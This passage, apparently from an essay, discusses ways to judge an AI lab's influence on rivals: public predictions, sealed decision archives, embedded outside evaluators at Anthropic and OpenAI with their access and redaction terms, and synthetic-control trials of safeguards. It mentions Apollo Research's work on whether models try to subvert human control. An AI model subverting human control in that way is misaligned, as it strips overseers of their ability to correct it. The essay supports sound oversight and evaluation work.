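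Karnofsky's prediction about quality also depended on Anthropic doing a good job, and its first attempt had problems. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but had surveyed too few people and counted one missing answer as a negative. Weak reports from rivals wouldn't refute Karnofsky, because the rivals might be matching a weak example, so the judges would have to grade Anthropic's documents too.

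A university or a forecasting website could run such tests cheaply, and critics should enter predictions too. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes OpenAI hurry could predict that OpenAI will move up more releases after Anthropic launches a model than after Google does. The main danger is that people will register only predictions they expect to come true. A public prediction can also change the result, for example if a rival holds back a roadmap to keep Anthropic's prediction from coming true.

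### Decision records to open later

To check whether OpenAI had brought a release forward, we would need to know the release date it originally planned, which labs usually keep secret. A lab could deposit dated minutes and drafts with an outside archive that agrees to open them in, say, five years. These records would help explain why OpenAI adopted a framework or why Anthropic delayed a training run.

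The most useful record would show what the managers would have done if their main reason had been absent, which ordinary minutes leave out. For example, before Anthropic delayed its training run, each manager could have written down the start date they would choose if nobody outside the company would ever hear about the delay. If most had chosen January anyway, public pressure probably wasn't the reason. Hindsight couldn't have distorted their answers, because they would have written them before knowing the outcome.

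The lab must not be able to choose which records the archive opens. Otherwise it could deposit two contradictory memos and later reveal only the convenient one. It should agree in advance which kinds of decision it will document, and the archive should open all records from the same period together.

Lawsuits and share sales already make some records public. OpenAI's founding emails came out through a lawsuit, though lawyers look for documents that bear on their case, and a historian may need different ones. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It meets that threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.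 On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so a filing is fairly good evidence of what a company believed at the time. It is much weaker evidence of what the company did because of that belief.

People write differently for different readers, as two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators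 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence may have been accurate, and writers often drop uncertainty when they shorten a document. But a factor of two was also the threshold in Anthropic's policy, so the sentence left out doubt about whether that threshold had been reached, which was what readers most needed to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

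The private version had an audience too, because Anthropic gave it to METR. Deposited minutes would have the same problem. Managers who know that historians will read the minutes may sound more principled in them and have their frank discussions by phone. Keeping the minutes sealed for a long time would help. So would depositing records that staff need for their work, such as release calendars and computing budgets, because a team that enters a false release date will confuse its own colleagues. Calendars rarely contain motives, but they would show whether a rival repeatedly moved its release dates after Anthropic's launches. Critics need that evidence to show that Anthropic speeds up its competitors.

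### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators could look at some of these records now, if labs let them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that six METR staff members have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto their analysis. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

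OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's alignment tests and warns that the access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert human control.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
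|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six weeks, from early December | Six staff for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Limited access to training, tests and internal use |
| Company's power over publication | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can request redactions, and allows no results on internal-only models | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
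| What evaluators may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions limit the conclusions |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with the fuller, "employee level" access that Sam Altman had pledged. Altman made that pledge on 12 September, the same day Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the same thing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic. But OpenAI presents the pilot as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies, including Anthropic, promised to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic may therefore have prompted Altman's pledge, while the Accord may have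 prompted the weaker pilot that followed.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what researchers can learn from this kind of access. METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, improvement was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

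Outsiders could easily have missed this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable worry for a safety-focused lab, but the same reason would also suit any company that wanted to protect its trade secrets. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had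 several plausible interpretations, so another group might have reached different conclusions, and readers can't examine the evidence for themselves.

A count of redactions would be a poor guide to how open a lab is, because evaluators with more access will have more confidential information to leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the three reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, while their colleagues studying the pace of research had seen data on computing, training and unreleased models.

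The acceleration study also concerns the effect of AI tools, rather than of Anthropic's strategy. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR did not estimate how fast OpenAI or Google would be moving without competition from Anthropic.

Evaluators inside OpenAI could investigate that by asking which projects the company had sped up because of Anthropic. But their current agreements cover the behaviour and monitoring of models, and the terms are poorly suited to studying motives. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A manager's account of why a deadline moved might meet neither condition.

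Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but that the companies provide access to their models and free use of them. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February and August reports are some evidence of independence. A second evaluator with no such ties would provide stronger evidence by reading the same unredacted material.

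METR and Anthropic could also deposit the full assessment in an archive now and publish it in a few years, when details that would help a competitor in November 2026 will probably be obsolete. Transluce has a partial version of this safeguard, since it will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At least a few people outside OpenAI's management can then compare those findings with what the public sees.

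### Trials inside a lab

Records can show why a lab adopted a safeguard, but the lab could find out whether it works by running an experiment. Suppose Anthropic wants to know whether AI agents cause fewer incidents if a second employee has to approve the agents' access to important systems. It could choose six of twelve teams at random to start using the rule now, and have the other six start three months later. Every team would get the rule, and during those three months the teams still waiting would show how often incidents happen without it.

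There are 924 ways to choose six teams from twelve. If the rule did nothing, the chance of randomly picking the six teams that were going to improve most would be 1/924, or about 0.1%. In a synthetic control with one lab and five donors, the equivalent chance can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17%. A single company with enough teams can therefore run a much more sensitive test than a comparison of labs across the whole industry.

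Testing a safety measure on only some accounts can mislead a lab if the measure also affects the other accounts. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (Abadie and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a ride-sharing company that wants to test higher pay. If it pays some drivers more, they may work longer hours and take passengers from other drivers in the same city, which makes higher pay look more effective than it is. Similarly, if a lab put a new filter on half its accounts, people it blocked could move to the other half. The company can avoid much of this problem by testing whole cities, and the lab by testing whole products, but then each has only a few cities or products to choose from.

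Choosing at random which product gets a new safeguard works badly when a lab has only a few products. Suppose a lab has four, with 2, 4, 6 and 12 incidents per 1,000 tasks, and can try the safeguard on only one. A random choice has a one in four chance of picking the product with 12. No average of the other three, however weighted, can exceed 6, so the product with the safeguard would differ from its comparison by at least 6 incidents per 1,000 tasks before the trial began. Such gaps balance out on average over many randomised trials, but as Abadie and Zhao point out, that doesn't help much when a researcher can run only one.

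Their solution is to choose the treated units deliberately. Let *X*ⱼ stand for what we know about unit *j* before the trial, and let *X̄* be the average over all units. The researcher looks for weights *w* for the treated units and *v* for the controls that make

‖*X̄* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*X*ⱼ‖² + ‖*X̄* − Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*X*ⱼ‖²

as small as possible. The bars measure distance, so both groups should look like the whole population. The weights follow the same rules as in an ordinary synthetic control, and no unit can be in both groups. The researcher can also limit how many units receive the treatment.

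The four products average 6 incidents, so the lab should try the safeguard on the product that had 6. For the control, it can use a weighted average of two other products, with 75% weight on the one that had 4 incidents and 25% on the one that had 12, which also comes to 6. Suppose the treated product then falls to 4 incidents, while one control product stays at 4 and the other falls from 12 to 10. The control average is now 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, so the estimated effect is 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 incidents. A before-and-after comparison of the treated product alone would have given 4 − 6 = −2.

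With real products, the lab would match on more than one characteristic, such as the type of customer and how much freedom the agents have. It could also give more weight to making the treated and control groups similar to each other, and less to making them representative of all the company's products. It would then learn more reliably what the safeguard did for the products that received it, but less about what the safeguard would do in other products.

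A lab shouldn't withhold a proven protection against biological weapons from some users in order to measure it. Trials are better suited to safeguards of uncertain value, and to the weeks when engineers are installing a new safeguard product by product anyway. Hired testers could try the same attacks on each product, so nobody would have to wait for real harm. The lab would have to run the trial, but embedded evaluators could do the random assignment and publish the result even if it was disappointing. Staff who know they are in a trial may take extra care for a while. Teams may also copy the new safeguard before their turn, which would make it look less effective.

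Even a well-run trial of this kind measures only the effect of a practice, not the effect of the lab's existence. The teams with and without the new rule all work for Anthropic, under the same leaders and the same RSP. If competition from Anthropic makes OpenAI train models faster, it does so regardless of which teams have the rule, so comparing the teams would not show that effect.

The result could still be used in a larger estimate. Suppose a trial shows that a rule prevents 30 incidents a year, and decision records show that two rivals of similar size adopted it a year early because of Anthropic. If the rule works equally well at both, Anthropic's example prevented about 60 incidents. To judge the whole strategy, we would still have to weigh that benefit against any speedup in AI development caused by competition from Anthropic.
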